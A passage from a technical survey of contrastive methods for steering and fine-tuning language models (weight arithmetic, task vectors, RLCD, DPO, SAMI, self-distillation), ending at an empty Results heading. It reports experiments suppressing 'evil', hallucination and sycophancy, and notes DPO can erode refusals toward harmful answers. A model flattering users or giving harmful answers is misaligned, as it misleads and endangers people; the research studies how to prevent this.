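The shared part c could include the topics of the training examples, the format of the answers, the habits of whoever wrote them and any general loss of ability. These should cancel if both runs use the same requests, source of answers and settings. A property that differs between the two sets of examples remains after the subtraction. For instance, if preferred answers are longer than rejected ones, tuning one model on each set would not remove the length bias.

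Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable Style Arithmetic with Language Models*, used two-sided differences to control writing style. GPT-4o-mini answered 7,000 everyday requests in opposite styles, such as concise and verbose, and they fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-3B on each set. They then set the weights to

θ₋ + λ(θ₊ − θ₋)

Setting λ = 0 gives the concise model and λ = 1 the verbose one. They varied λ from −0.5 to 1.5, going past each model by half the distance between them. At the verbose end, λ = 1.5 corresponds to α = 0.5.

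Their control error measures how far the relationship between λ and style departs from a straight line, so lower is better. They also added the same differences to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a separately trained chat model. The transfer ratio compares how quickly the style changed in that model and in the original experiment.

| Style | How they measured it | Control error × 100 | Transfer ratio, chat | Transfer ratio, mathematics |
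|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Number of tokens | 1.34 | 1.23 | 0.38 |
| Vocabulary | Syllables per word | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Sentence complexity | Distance between related words | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| Sentiment | Classifier | 1.49 | 0.35 | not tested |
| Politeness | Classifier | 1.58 | 0.69 | not tested |

The average error, including separate tests of length in mathematics and programming, was 0.73. It was 0.67 for a method that runs both models and averages their hidden states, and 2.20 for one that averages their output probabilities. The second comparison is weak evidence about the general rule, which extrapolates logits instead of probabilities.

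Changing the style had side effects. Answer quality declined gradually past the trained extremes. In programming, answers of moderate length passed the most tests, and overly concise mathematical answers can leave out necessary steps. The length difference also changed sentence complexity. Wang and colleagues measured this overlap between styles and chose the six pairs with the least overlap for their main demonstration of combining two styles, so the styles in other pairs are probably harder to control separately.

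Working with weights also saves the most computation when combining styles. Applying two styles to a separate chat model by contrasting outputs would take five models and five passes per token, while combining the weights takes one model and one pass per token.

### Turning prompts into weight changes

Style Arithmetic still needs two fine-tuning runs for every style. Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, get a change in weights from prompts alone. They tested it on three traits: evil, hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each trait, they follow these steps:

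1. Ask the model 20 questions under five system prompts that encourage the trait and five that discourage it, with ten answers each time. A second language model removes incoherent answers and those that don't fit the prompt.
2. Average the model's hidden states over each group of answers and subtract one average from the other. Scaling the result to length 1 gives a direction, s.
3. Choose a matrix W that writes to those hidden states, in this case the output matrix of an attention layer, and replace it with W + k s qᵀ, where k is a small coefficient.

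When the layer receives an input x, the edit adds k(q · x)s to the output, so the vector q determines how far each input moves the output along s. To build q, Perin and colleagues split W into the input directions it responds to and add these up in proportion to the strength of each response. They reverse any direction that points away from the average input, so that the average input moves the output towards the trait. The matrix s qᵀ has the same overall size as W, so their k values of 0.03 to 0.05 change each matrix by 3% to 5% of its size.

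#### Effects on traits and ability

They subtracted the edit to suppress a trait, then used system prompts that told the model to show it. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 100. Each cell below gives the trait score (lower is better), followed by the percentage of school mathematics problems solved.

| Model and trait | No edit | Training-free vector | One-sided task vector | Two-sided vector |
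|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, evil | 95.4 / 77.1 | 0.5 / 76.7 | 8.6 / 75.9 | 1.6 / 77.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, hallucination | 97.5 / 77.1 | 1.9 / 78.5 | 26.0 / 75.6 | 3.3 / 0.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, sycophancy | 92.1 / 77.1 | 14.6 / 77.0 | 32.3 / 76.7 | 24.9 / 77.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, evil | 69.9 / 78.5 | 0.2 / 77.6 | 24.5 / 79.7 | 0.0 / 15.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, hallucination | 79.9 / 78.5 | 0.1 / 72.6 | 33.7 / 76.7 | 0.0 / 74.6 |
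| Qwen 2.5 7B, sycophancy | 64.7 / 78.5 | 3.1 / 78.7 | 10.5 / 79.8 | 5.8 / 80.4 |

Subtracting the training-free vectors strongly suppressed every trait. Mathematics scores fell by at most 5.9 points and MMLU scores by at most 2.1. Adding the vectors, without a prompt that encouraged the trait, raised the evil score from 0 to about 62 on both models. The one-sided task vectors raised it more, to 95.6 on Llama and 74.5 on Qwen.

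The edits also affected traits they did not target. On Llama, the edit against hallucination lowered the evil score from 95.4 to 26.2 and the sycophancy score from 92.1 to 50.6. On Qwen, it suppressed evil slightly more than the edit against evil did. One possible reason is that the edits partly make the model ignore system prompt instructions to behave badly, which would lower all three scores.

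Results on separate tests of moral judgement, truthfulness and sycophancy fit that explanation. Llama's scores moved in the expected direction in 11 of 12 cases, but by much less. For example, subtracting the hallucination edit raised accuracy on TruthfulQA only from 37.6% to 39.2%.

Subtracting all three edits together kept every trait score on Llama below 2 without lowering its mathematics score, but its answers in the sycophancy test became less coherent. They scored 61 out of 100 for coherence, below the minimum of 70 that Perin and colleagues had required when choosing the strength of each edit. On Qwen, the same combination lowered the mathematics score from 78.5% to 69.6%.

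### Where weight changes and activation shifts differ

The direction s is an ordinary activation steering vector, but adding it to the hidden states during generation worked less well than the weight edit, lowering Llama's evil score only to 58.7. The weight edit also gave a better balance between changing the trait and preserving the model's ability when Perin and colleagues applied both methods at the same layer over a range of strengths.

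In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) worked out when shifting a model's hidden states is equivalent to changing its weights. For small changes, a shift can often have the same effect as a weight change, but this depends on where the shift is applied. Each block of a language model contains a small network that ends in a matrix. Only a shift after this network can account for a change to that matrix.

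Another difference comes from the way a block adds its input to the network's result. In simplified form, a block computes

x + W F(x)

where x is the input and F(x) is what the network has computed before its final matrix W. Changing W affects only the second term. Steering the block's output with a linear adjustment changes both terms together, because by then they have already been added.

For example, let x be a single number, let W be 1, and let F(x) equal x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. The block then doubles positive inputs and leaves negative ones unchanged. Setting W to 2 triples positive inputs and still leaves negative ones unchanged. Keeping W at 1 and multiplying the block's output by 1.5 also triples positive inputs, but it changes negative ones too. In a real model, x and F(x) may lie in different directions, which makes them easier to separate by steering.

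These differences may matter little in practice when the activation shifts are trained. Adila and colleagues trained small adjustments to the hidden states after every block, and average accuracy came within 0.2 to 0.9 points of full fine-tuning. They caution that their equivalence may fail for large changes. A plain steering vector is more limited because it adds the same shift for every input, while the shift from a training-free weight edit varies with the input. That may explain part of the weight edit's advantage, although Perin and colleagues did not isolate this cause.

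### Testing one-sided and two-sided differences

Wang and colleagues compared Style Arithmetic with prompting, training on mixed data and running both models, but not with a one-sided difference. Perin and colleagues came closer to testing whether the second model helps. Their two-sided vectors suppressed all three traits more than their one-sided vectors did on both models, but in two of these six cases they also destroyed most of the model's ability to solve math problems.

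Differences in training confound the comparison. Perin and colleagues trained the one-sided models for five passes through the data, and the two-sided ones for at most 100 steps at a fifth of the learning rate. They then multiplied the difference by between 4 and 18. Multipliers that large could take the weights well beyond the range where the first-order link holds. But multiplier size can't be the whole explanation, since mathematical ability collapsed on Llama at 6 and mostly survived on Qwen at 18.

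*Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) offers indirect evidence that one-sided vectors contain unwanted changes. Subtracting a plain toxicity vector from Llama-2-7B did not reduce toxicity effectively without harming other abilities. The paper's method first removes what the toxicity vector shares with vectors from seven unrelated models, including ones trained on physics books and novels about Rome. Subtracting the remainder reduced toxicity and preserved accuracy on reasoning and general knowledge. This supports cancelling shared changes, but the shared part came from unrelated models, not an opposite one. A direct test would train both opposites with the same settings, then compare one-sided and two-sided vectors at strengths that change the target behaviour equally.

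## Training on outputs produced by a contrast

Style Arithmetic trains one model on each of two opposite styles and subtracts the weights. A developer can instead generate text from the two sides of a contrast and train a single model to prefer the text from the positive side. The trained model needs no second prompt or second pass. The developer can also read the text before training on it, and text is easier to inspect than a difference in logits or weights.

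### Pairs from opposed prompts

Preference pairs labelled by people are expensive. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model instead writes two answers to the same prompt and a language model scores them. The two answers are often about equally good, so the label can be close to a guess. *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a user wants help spreading a damaging claim about someone. Both answers helped, and the scoring model gave one a 57.7% chance of being better.

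RLCD, short for reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation, makes the two answers differ on purpose:

1. Take a conversation and write two versions of the prompt, one that encourages a principle and one that discourages it. For harmlessness, a short note just before the assistant's reply describes the coming response as harmless in one version and harmful in the other.
2. Run the same untrained model on each version to get one answer from each.
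3. Label the answer from the encouraging prompt as better, without checking it.
4. Train a preference model on these pairs, so that it learns to score answers.
5. Use the scores as the reward in reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

For the damaging claim, the encouraging prompt produced a warning about the consequences, and the discouraging one produced "By all means, please do".

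Yang and colleagues say the prompts should differ as much as possible in how strongly they bring out the target trait but as little as possible in wording, so that the answers do not also differ in unrelated ways. They suggest that matching the wording often deserves more attention, because training amplifies even a modest difference in the trait. For harmlessness, they wrote 16 pairs of phrases and picked one pair at random each time, which should reduce the effect of any single phrase's quirks.

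#### Comparison with AI-labelled pairs

They always trained LLaMA-7B, but generated the pairs with either LLaMA-7B or LLaMA-30B. The table compares RLCD with RLAIF. People rated 200 comparisons for each task on a scale where 4.5 means a tie, and GPT-4 judged 1,000.

| Task | 7B pairs, human score (RLCD / RLAIF) | 7B pairs, GPT-4 prefers RLCD | 30B pairs, human score (RLCD / RLAIF) | 30B pairs, GPT-4 prefers RLCD |
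|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 5.62 / 3.38 | 84.8% | 4.71 / 4.29 | 60.3% |
| Helpfulness | 5.88 / 3.12 | 85.4% | 4.51 / 4.49 | 47.8% |
| Story outlines | 5.97 / 3.03 | 78.5% | 4.76 / 4.24 | 35.9% |

RLCD's large lead at 7B mostly disappeared at 30B. To test why, Yang and colleagues kept RLCD's pairs but had the model relabel them with RLAIF's scoring prompts. With 7B pairs, GPT-4 preferred the model trained on the original labels in 86% to 89% of comparisons on the main measures. With 30B pairs, that fell to 54.6% for harmlessness and 36.4% for outlines. This suggests that the 7B model could write a good and a bad answer on request but could not reliably tell them apart afterwards, whereas the 30B model could. Today's models are far better judges than LLaMA-30B, so labelling each answer by the prompt that produced it probably has less of an advantage now.

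The RLCD paper also tests a model fine-tuned on the positive answers alone. When a 7B model generated the answer pairs, human raters scored RLCD and this model almost equally on harmlessness (4.51 and 4.49) but clearly preferred RLCD on helpfulness (5.73 to 3.27). GPT-4 favoured RLCD on both. Going by the human harmlessness ratings, though, the negative answers and the reinforcement learning that uses them may add little for some traits.

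The preference models were weak. On 2,000 harmlessness comparisons labelled by people, the preference model trained on RLCD pairs generated by a 7B model agreed with the human choice 52.4% of the time, slightly above the 50% expected by chance. The one trained on RLAIF pairs agreed 35.6% of the time. With pairs generated by a 30B model, agreement was 55.9% for RLCD and 45.7% for RLAIF.

### Direct preference optimisation

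RLCD trains a separate preference model before it trains the language model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which removes that stage by training the language model directly on the pairs. Most later work on pairs produced by a contrast uses DPO.

DPO starts from a standard assumption about human choices, the Bradley–Terry model. It says that the probability of someone preferring answer y+ to answer y− is σ(r(y+) − r(y−)), where r is the reward and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. The implicit reward, β h(y), can stand in for r, where h(y) is the log-ratio between the model being trained and its reference:

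h(y) = log(π(y|x) ÷ π_ref(y|x))

The loss for one pair is then

loss = −log σ(β h(y+) − β h(y−))

It is small when training has raised the preferred answer, relative to the reference, by much more than the other one. To see what a training step does, take the gradient with respect to the weights:

gradient = −β × w × (∇ log π(y+|x) − ∇ log π(y−|x))

w = σ(β h(y−) − β h(y+))

Training moves the weights against the gradient of the loss, so the ∇ log π(y+|x) term pushes the preferred answer's probability up and the other term pushes the rejected answer's probability down. The update subtracts a negative side from a positive side, as contrastive decoding does, but with gradients instead of logits.

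The factor w is larger the more wrongly the model ranks the pair. At the start of training the model equals its reference, so both log-ratios are zero and w is 0.5. If the implicit reward of the preferred answer is 2 higher than that of the rejected one, w drops to 0.12 and the pair has little further effect. If it is 2 lower, w rises to 0.88. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model's text degenerate. With the weighting, DPO matched or beat reinforcement learning on summarisation and dialogue, in models with up to 6 billion weights.

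### When both answers lose probability

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected answers, so it can fall while both become less likely. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trained GPT-2 Medium on 100 preference pairs. Between the first and the thousandth pass through the data, the average log-probability fell from −247.2 to −308.3 for the preferred answers and from −258.9 to −436.9 for the rejected ones. The training succeeded by DPO's measure because the gap grew from 11.7 to 128.6.

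The cause is that both pushes act on the same weights. Write g+ and g− for the gradients of the two log-probabilities, and let η collect the step size, β and w. By the first-order approximation used for task vectors, one step changes the log-probabilities by about

preferred answer: η (g+ · g+ − g+ · g−)

rejected answer: η (g+ · g− − g− · g−)

The gap changes by η times the squared length of g+ − g−, so it never shrinks. But the preferred answer becomes less likely whenever g+ · g− is larger than g+ · g+. For example, in a model with a single weight, if g+ is 1 and g− is 3, the preferred answer's log-probability falls by 2η and the rejected answer's falls by 6η. The gap widens by 4η even though both answers become less likely.

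This happens when the two answers are similar, since similar answers have similar gradients. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) derives the same condition in a theorem on how DPO changes the two probabilities. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a single training step on one pair also raised the probability of answers that resembled the preferred one, and barely affected unrelated ones.

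#### Where the probability goes

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term likelihood displacement for a drop in the probability of preferred answers during training. They produced it even when training on a single prompt with two one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and the probability of "Yes" rose. When they trained it to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.96 to 0.27, but the lost probability went to harmless variants such as "yes" with a space before it.

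Subtraction can make an opposite answer more likely. "No" and "Never" share most of their meaning, so subtracting "Never" from "No" cancels much of it. If "Never" is more strongly negative, the remainder can point towards "Yes".

The same thing can happen with safety training. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO to refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate on a safety benchmark dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. Probability had moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. They then scored each pair for similarity, using the model's hidden states. If H+ and H− are the sums of the hidden states over the two answers, the score is

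H+ · H− − H+ · H+

This score has the same form as the change in the preferred answer's log-probability, but with hidden states in place of gradients and the sign reversed. Removing high-scoring pairs prevented the loss of refusals better than adding an ordinary fine-tuning term that rewards the preferred answers.

#### Pushing down answers that are already unlikely

Besides similarity, the rejected answer's probability matters. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) traces much of the damage to rejected answers to which the model already assigns very low probability. Lowering that probability further teaches the model little about the preference, but softmax must redistribute what is removed, and much of it goes to whatever was already most likely. The paper calls this squeezing, a term from earlier work.

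On Pythia-410M, a small model, DPO lowered the log-probability of preferred answers by 11.9 and of rejected answers by 26.4. The log-probability of unrelated answers fell by 27.6, while that of the model's most likely output rose by 5.9. A fall of 11.9 makes a whole answer about 150,000 times less likely. Spread evenly over a 100-token answer, it lowers each token's probability by only about 11%, so the text may still read normally.

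Their remedy multiplies the rejected answer's log-ratio by a factor that shrinks once the model gives that answer's tokens a low average probability. Preferred answers then gained 1.2 to 1.3 instead of losing 11.9. The gap between preferred and rejected answers grew less in this healthier training, by 8.5 to 8.9 instead of 14.5.

These findings complicate the advice to match the two prompts closely. If both prompts produce refusals that differ by a few words, the pair is the kind that causes displacement under DPO. If one produces a refusal and the other a harmful answer, the pair should be safer to train on. But an extreme negative prompt may produce a rejected answer that the model would almost never give otherwise, and lowering that answer's probability further risks squeezing.

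### Matching answers to their principles

*Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information* (Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues, 2024) describes SAMI, which treats each answer as right for the principles it was written under, whereas RLCD always treats one side as better. A language model first writes principles and their opposites, which SAMI combines into short lists called constitutions. The model being trained then answers each request once under each of several constitutions. SAMI computes the probability of every answer under every constitution, and training raises the probability of each answer under its own constitution relative to the other combinations.

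With two constitutions, A and B, and their answers y_A and y_B, the part of the objective that concerns y_A is, apart from constants,

log σ(log p(y_A|A) − log p(y_A|B)) + log σ(log p(y_A|A) − log p(y_B|A))

The first term compares one answer under two prompts, using the same log-ratio that a prompt contrast amplifies during generation. The second term compares two answers under one prompt, as DPO does, but without a reference model. Increasing the whole objective raises a lower bound on the mutual information between constitutions and answers. Li, Galley and colleagues used mutual information in 2015 to avoid dull replies.

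Fränken and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, which had no instruction tuning, for three rounds. GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original's on 66% of requests for help and 77% of potentially harmful requests. Against Mistral's own instruction-tuned version, its answers were preferred on 54% and 57%, respectively. Each set had 250 requests, so the 54% could easily be chance. The researchers corrected for length by averaging the win rate among answers longer than the original model's with the win rate among the rest.

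The model that writes the principles can be weaker than the model trained on them. Mixtral-8x7B won 65% of comparisons on summarisation after training on constitutions written by the smaller instruction-tuned Mistral. In a test with more varied principles, such as summarising like a pirate, Llama-3-70B won up to 68% of comparisons on principles used in training and 67% on new ones. It had apparently learned to follow principles in general, which RLCD does not aim to teach.

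Some of the constitutions used in SAMI training contain the opposite of the wanted principle, and the training rewards the model for following those too. A SAMI-trained model should therefore also become better at obeying a harmful constitution, but the dialogue tests used only a constitution that asked for helpful and harmless answers. The tests also did not measure over-refusal. In one example of improvement, the original model explained how to pick a lock, while the trained model recommended a locksmith.

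Pushing the objective too far made the model produce gibberish. Fränken and colleagues prevented this by making only a few weight updates in the early rounds. Penalizing changes in the model's outputs, the usual safeguard in reinforcement learning, did not help in their initial tests.

### Comparing contrasts by prompt, model and pipeline

Using different prompts is only one way to produce a better and a worse answer. *PopAlign* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares six ways. For each, GPT-4 and PairRM, a model trained to rank answers, judged whether the answer labelled as better was actually better. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the labels, on samples of 200 pairs.

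| Source of the contrast | Better answer / worse answer | GPT-4 | PairRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt: prefix, as in RLCD | Good / bad description before the reply | 75.5% | 56.5% |
| Prompt: examples | After good / bad sample answers | 76.5% | 65.5% |
| Prompt: planning | After thinking about how to answer well / badly | 91.5% | 85.5% |
| Model: size | Yi-34B-Chat / Yi-6B-Chat | 88.0% | 73.0% |
| Model: ranking | Yi-34B-Chat / Vicuna-33B | 84.0% | 65.5% |
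| Pipeline: revision | Revised answer / first attempt | 55.5% | 50.5% |

RLCD-style prefixes mislabelled about a quarter of the pairs, as judged by GPT-4. Having the model first plan a good or bad answer reduced this to less than a tenth, probably because the plan can be tailored to the request, whereas a fixed prefix elicits the same kind of bad answer every time. Revision produced almost no contrast.

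They then trained Yi-6B-Chat with DPO on all six kinds of pair together. The table shows the resulting model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 and how each alternative did in direct comparisons with PopAlign, where 50% is a tie.

| Training data | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Harmlessness, against PopAlign | Helpfulness, against PopAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.8% | 48.4% | 36.0% |
| RLAIF pairs | 11.7% | 49.5% | 34.5% |
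| RLCD pairs | 16.9% | 35.9% | 47.2% |
| Pairs with the dataset's own labels | 15.8% | 50.9% | 50.2% |
| All six contrasts | 19.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The gains were in helpfulness. On harmlessness, PopAlign was only slightly better than its starting model, Yi-6B-Chat, and RLCD's pairs seem to have made that model less harmless. Unlike the LLaMA models in the RLCD experiments, Yi-6B-Chat was already a trained chatbot, so it had more safety training to lose. PopAlign also makes six pairs for every request, so part of its lead over RLCD may come from having more data. When Wang and colleagues trained on each contrast separately, planning improved helpfulness the most, and the contrast between differently ranked models improved harmlessness the most.

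### Training on contrastively decoded text

In all of these methods, each answer comes from one side of the contrast, and the comparison happens during training. A developer can also apply the contrast at each token while generating text, then train on that text. The second pass is then needed only when making the data, not every time someone uses the model.

#### From a weak model to a strong one

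*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* trains a strong model on answers generated by contrasting two versions of a weaker model with 3 billion weights, one from before DPO and one from after. The method first fine-tunes the strong model on these answers. It then runs a round of DPO, with the contrastive answers as the preferred ones and the strong model's own ordinary answers as the rejected ones.

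The paper's α runs the opposite way to the general rule. Call it a. The score for each token is

log p+ − (1 − a) log p−

so a = 1 means no contrast and a = 0 means a full subtraction. In the terms used here, the strength is (1 − a)/a and the built-in temperature is 1/a. The paper's best results came at a between 0.3 and 0.5, which is a strength between 2.3 and 1. One passage in the paper blames the poor results at high a on too much contrast, but by its own formula those settings have too little.

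The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, with the length-controlled rate first and the raw rate second.

| Training of the strong model | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.3 / 30.2 | 28.1 / 28.1 |
| Fine-tuning on ordinary answers from the weak model after DPO | 33.0 / 31.0 | 28.7 / 28.8 |
| Fine-tuning on contrastive answers | 38.7 / 43.1 | 33.7 / 34.3 |
| The same, followed by DPO | 43.0 / 51.9 | 38.3 / 41.2 |

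The two middle rows differ only in the contrast, which added 5 to 6 points to the length-controlled rate. The weak Qwen model scored 29.4% after its own DPO, so the strong model improved by learning from a teacher worse than itself. On Qwen, the full method raised the raw rate by 21.7 points and the length-controlled rate by 10.7, which suggests the model's answers also became longer. Scores on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by less than a point, but none of them measured refusals.

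#### Instruction tuning

In April 2026, *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding*, by Ichinose, Ma and colleagues, applied a similar contrast to instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow requests. They scored each candidate token by its log-probability under an instruction-tuned model minus its log-probability under the same model before any such training, and always chose the highest-scoring token. This is the score used in the original contrastive decoding, again with a plausibility cutoff. They reasoned that fine-tuning cannot easily pass on a teacher's factual knowledge, so the data should contain as much of the instruction-following behaviour and as little else as possible.

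They used three teacher models to answer about 250,000 requests this way, then trained three student models on each teacher's answers. For all nine teacher-student pairs, this gave a higher raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 than training on the teacher's ordinary answers, by 5.1 points on average. After controlling for length, the average gain was 3.4 points, and one pair's win rate fell from 47.9% to 44.1%. On MT-Bench, which has only 80 conversations, the contrast helped five pairs and hurt four.

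Surprisingly, a judge model gave the contrastive answers about the same scores as the ordinary ones. Ichinose and colleagues explain the contrastive answers' value as training data through the first-order relationship between weights and logits. Under this relationship, a token has a high log-ratio when learning to predict it moves the weights in much the same direction as the teacher's own training did.

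They checked this by training the teacher's original version on the text and comparing the resulting change in weights with the teacher's actual change. For the fully trained Olmo-3, the cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, rose from 0.132 with ordinary answers to 0.149 with contrastive ones. The difference fits the explanation, but both values are low, so most of the change in weights went in other directions. Unlike adding a task vector, training on text allows the student to have a different architecture. They did not examine whether the answers were harmful.

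#### Detoxifying a corpus

Another study from April 2026, *Detoxification for LLM* by Shao, Wang and colleagues, used a contrast to clean training text. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model on a collection of hate speech to serve as the anti-expert. A larger Qwen model then rewrote each text under an instruction to remove the toxicity and keep the meaning. At each step the program measured how far the two models' predictions differed, selected the tokens that the toxic model favoured most, and computed

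new logit = rewriting model's logit − d × |toxic model's logit|

for those tokens only. The number d, between 0 and 1, grows with the difference between the two predictions, and so does the number of tokens selected. Because the formula subtracts the size of the toxic logit instead of a difference between logits, it departs from the general rule. The program sampled several rewrites at different temperatures and kept the one with the best combination of low toxicity and similar meaning.

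Shao and colleagues then fine-tuned four other models on the rewritten collection. The table gives toxicity (as a fraction) and variety, both measured in the same way as in the DExperts results.

| Model | Toxicity, categories in the data | Toxicity, a new category | Perplexity | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.54 → 0.18 | 0.40 → 0.19 | 17.5 → 21.5 | 0.46 → 0.22 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.59 → 0.16 | 0.55 → 0.18 | 7.5 → 18.4 | 0.44 → 0.21 |
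| OPT-6.7B | 0.79 → 0.16 | 0.84 → 0.19 | 16.7 → 22.9 | 0.45 → 0.26 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.59 → 0.13 | 0.56 → 0.15 | 10.7 → 25.0 | 0.46 → 0.21 |

Most of the drop in toxicity came from the contrast. With one rewrite per text, the instruction alone lowered GPT-2 XL's toxicity from 0.54 to 0.48, and adding the contrast lowered it to 0.26. Variety in that comparison was 0.32 with or without the contrast, so much of the lost variety seems to come from fine-tuning on rewritten text of any kind. When a 7-billion-weight model did the rewriting instead of the 3-billion-weight one, the contrast made almost no difference.

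### What a model inherits from mismatched prompts

Suppose one prompt asks for a careful, harmless answer and the other asks for a harmful one. The preferred answers will probably be longer as well as safer. If every preferred answer is harmless and 100 tokens longer than its rejected partner, a preference model that gives 3 points for harmlessness has exactly the same loss as one that gives 0.03 points per token and ignores harmlessness, so the data can't be used to tell which is right. Reinforcement learning with the second preference model would teach the language model to write longer answers.

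Human labels usually contain some pairs in which the shorter answer won, and those pairs help separate the two explanations. Labels from prompts may contain hardly any such pairs, because the same difference between the prompts affects every pair. The same applies to tone, formatting, hedging and stock phrases. A developer who notices the problem while using a contrast during generation can lower the strength or change the negative prompt, but a trained model keeps the behavior until someone retrains it.

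Matching the prompts' wording reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because the answers can still differ in unintended ways. RLCD's prompts for helpfulness asked for a helpful or an unhelpful response, and helpful responses tend to be longer. When asked what Thomas Edison invented, the RLCD-trained model wrote about 130 words, while the model fine-tuned on positive answers alone replied "The light bulb." The long answer is more useful, but a model that had learned only to write more would also have written a long answer. GPT-4's judgments of the models' answers could also reflect its known preference for long answers.

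The problem is clearest when the pairs come from revision. Wang and colleagues found that many of the revised answers the judges rejected were too long and detailed. A model asked to improve an already good answer tends to add to it, so training on these pairs teaches a model that more detail is better.

Training models to prefer shorter answers can also do harm. *ChainPrune* (2026) reports that reasoning got worse when DPO was used this way, and links this to the probabilities of both answers rising or falling together. In one of its pairs, the two solutions to an equation use the same algebra and differ mainly in some repeated steps. When two answers are this similar, DPO can make the preferred one less likely.

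A developer can check for a length bias before training by counting how often the preferred answer is the longer one. If the share is close to 100%, the developer can drop pairs until the lengths balance, or add prompts in which the positive side asks for brevity. Differences in tone are harder to count, but the developer can train a simple classifier on style features alone, such as punctuation and common phrases, and measure how well it predicts which answer is preferred.

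## Contrastive signals for individual tokens during training

A preference pair marks one whole answer as better than another without showing which words made it better. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers has the same limitation. In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common method, the model writes several answers to a problem and a program checks each result. Every token in an answer then gets the same score, called the advantage:

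advantage = (answer's reward − group's average reward) ÷ group's standard deviation

The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If six of eight answers are correct, every token in a correct answer gets an advantage of 0.58 and every token in a wrong one gets −1.73. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and all the tokens in a wrong answer less likely, even if only one step was mistaken. A contrastive signal can instead give each token its own score.

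### On-policy self-distillation

Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher model's predictions. It is on-policy when the student writes the text and the teacher only scores it, so the training covers mistakes that the student really makes. In on-policy self-distillation, the same model does both jobs:

1. The model answers a question without help.
2. The same model reads the question again with extra information, such as a correct solution, and computes the probability of each token in the answer it has already written.
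3. Each token's score is its log-ratio, with the informed predictions as the positive side and the ordinary ones as the negative side.
4. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely.

A token whose probability rises from 20% to 40% when the model is given the solution scores log 2, or about 0.69. Scoring the finished answer takes only one forward pass.

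On average, these updates move the model's ordinary predictions towards its informed ones. In the general rule, this is the case α = 0, where the target is the positive side itself. But the student can't see the solution, so it can most easily imitate features that don't depend on the solution, such as tone.

### Style drift

A model that is given a solution writes shorter, more assertive text and hedges less. Pan, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *RLCSD*, call this "privilege-induced style drift" and measured it on mathematics problems. They counted digits, operators and mathematical words as task tokens, and punctuation, line breaks, connectives such as "Therefore", hedges such as "Wait" and small words such as "the" as style tokens. Ignoring sign, the solution changed the log-probability of style tokens by 0.263 on average and that of task tokens by 0.083, so the typical change in probability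 was a factor of about 1.30 for style tokens and 1.09 for task tokens.

This way of sorting tokens is crude. "If" and "or" count as style although they can express the logic of an argument, and "Wait" often introduces a check of the previous step. Some tokens counted as style may therefore be part of the reasoning, which would make the drift more harmful. A student without the solution still needs to explore and check its work, and training it to write like someone who knows the answer discourages both.

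The training runs fit this explanation. On mathematics, all four earlier self-distillation methods that Pan and colleagues tested shortened the answers, and two of them sharply reduced the reward. For Qwen3-4B, the best of the four raised average accuracy from 75.5% to 76.7% and the worst lowered it to 74.0%, while GRPO reached 77.0%.

### Subtracting the effect of a wrong solution

RLCSD, short for reinforcement learning with contrastive on-policy self-distillation, also scores each token with a wrong solution in view:

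1. The model writes eight answers to a problem and a program checks them. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, the method skips the problem.
2. The model computes the probability of each token in an answer with a correct solution in view, and again with each of four wrong solutions, drawn from its other attempts at the problem.
3. The contrast is e = log(probability with the correct solution) − log(average probability with the wrong solutions).
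4. The method limits its size with r = 0.5 × tanh(e ÷ 1.3). The function tanh is nearly proportional to small inputs and levels off at 1 and −1, so r stays between −0.5 and 0.5.
5. If r is larger than 0.02 in either direction, the method adds it to the token's ordinary advantage. If the sum would have the opposite sign, the method sets it to zero.

Correct and wrong solutions appear in the same template, which presents both as correct reference solutions. Having a solution in view should therefore affect both sides similarly, and the effect should largely cancel. RLCD's advice to word two opposed prompts similarly has the same purpose.

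Suppose six of the eight answers are correct, and a token in one of them is twice as likely with the correct solution as with the wrong ones. Then e is 0.69 and r is 0.24, which raises the token's advantage from 0.58 to 0.82. If the token were half as likely instead, its advantage would drop to 0.33. With these settings, the rule about signs matters only when seven of the eight answers have the same outcome. In any other group, the advantage has a magnitude of at least 0.58, and r is too small to reverse its sign.

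Only 20% to 30% of tokens pass the threshold of 0.02. RLCSD averages their updates separately, because the other tokens would otherwise outweigh them.

#### Results

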